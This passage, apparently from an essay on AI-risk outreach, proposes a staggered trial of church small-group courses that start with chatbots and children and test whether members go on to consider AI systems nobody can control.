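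Courses reach fewer people but get closer to daily life, as the lessons on saving energy did in Georgia's Southern Baptist churches. Faith Leaders for Secure AI already offers a small-group study on AI, but no results seem to be available. A course that began with chatbots and children would match what members already worry about. A few dozen congregations could find out within a year whether members would go on to consider systems that nobody can control, if half of the congregations took the course first and the other half waited.
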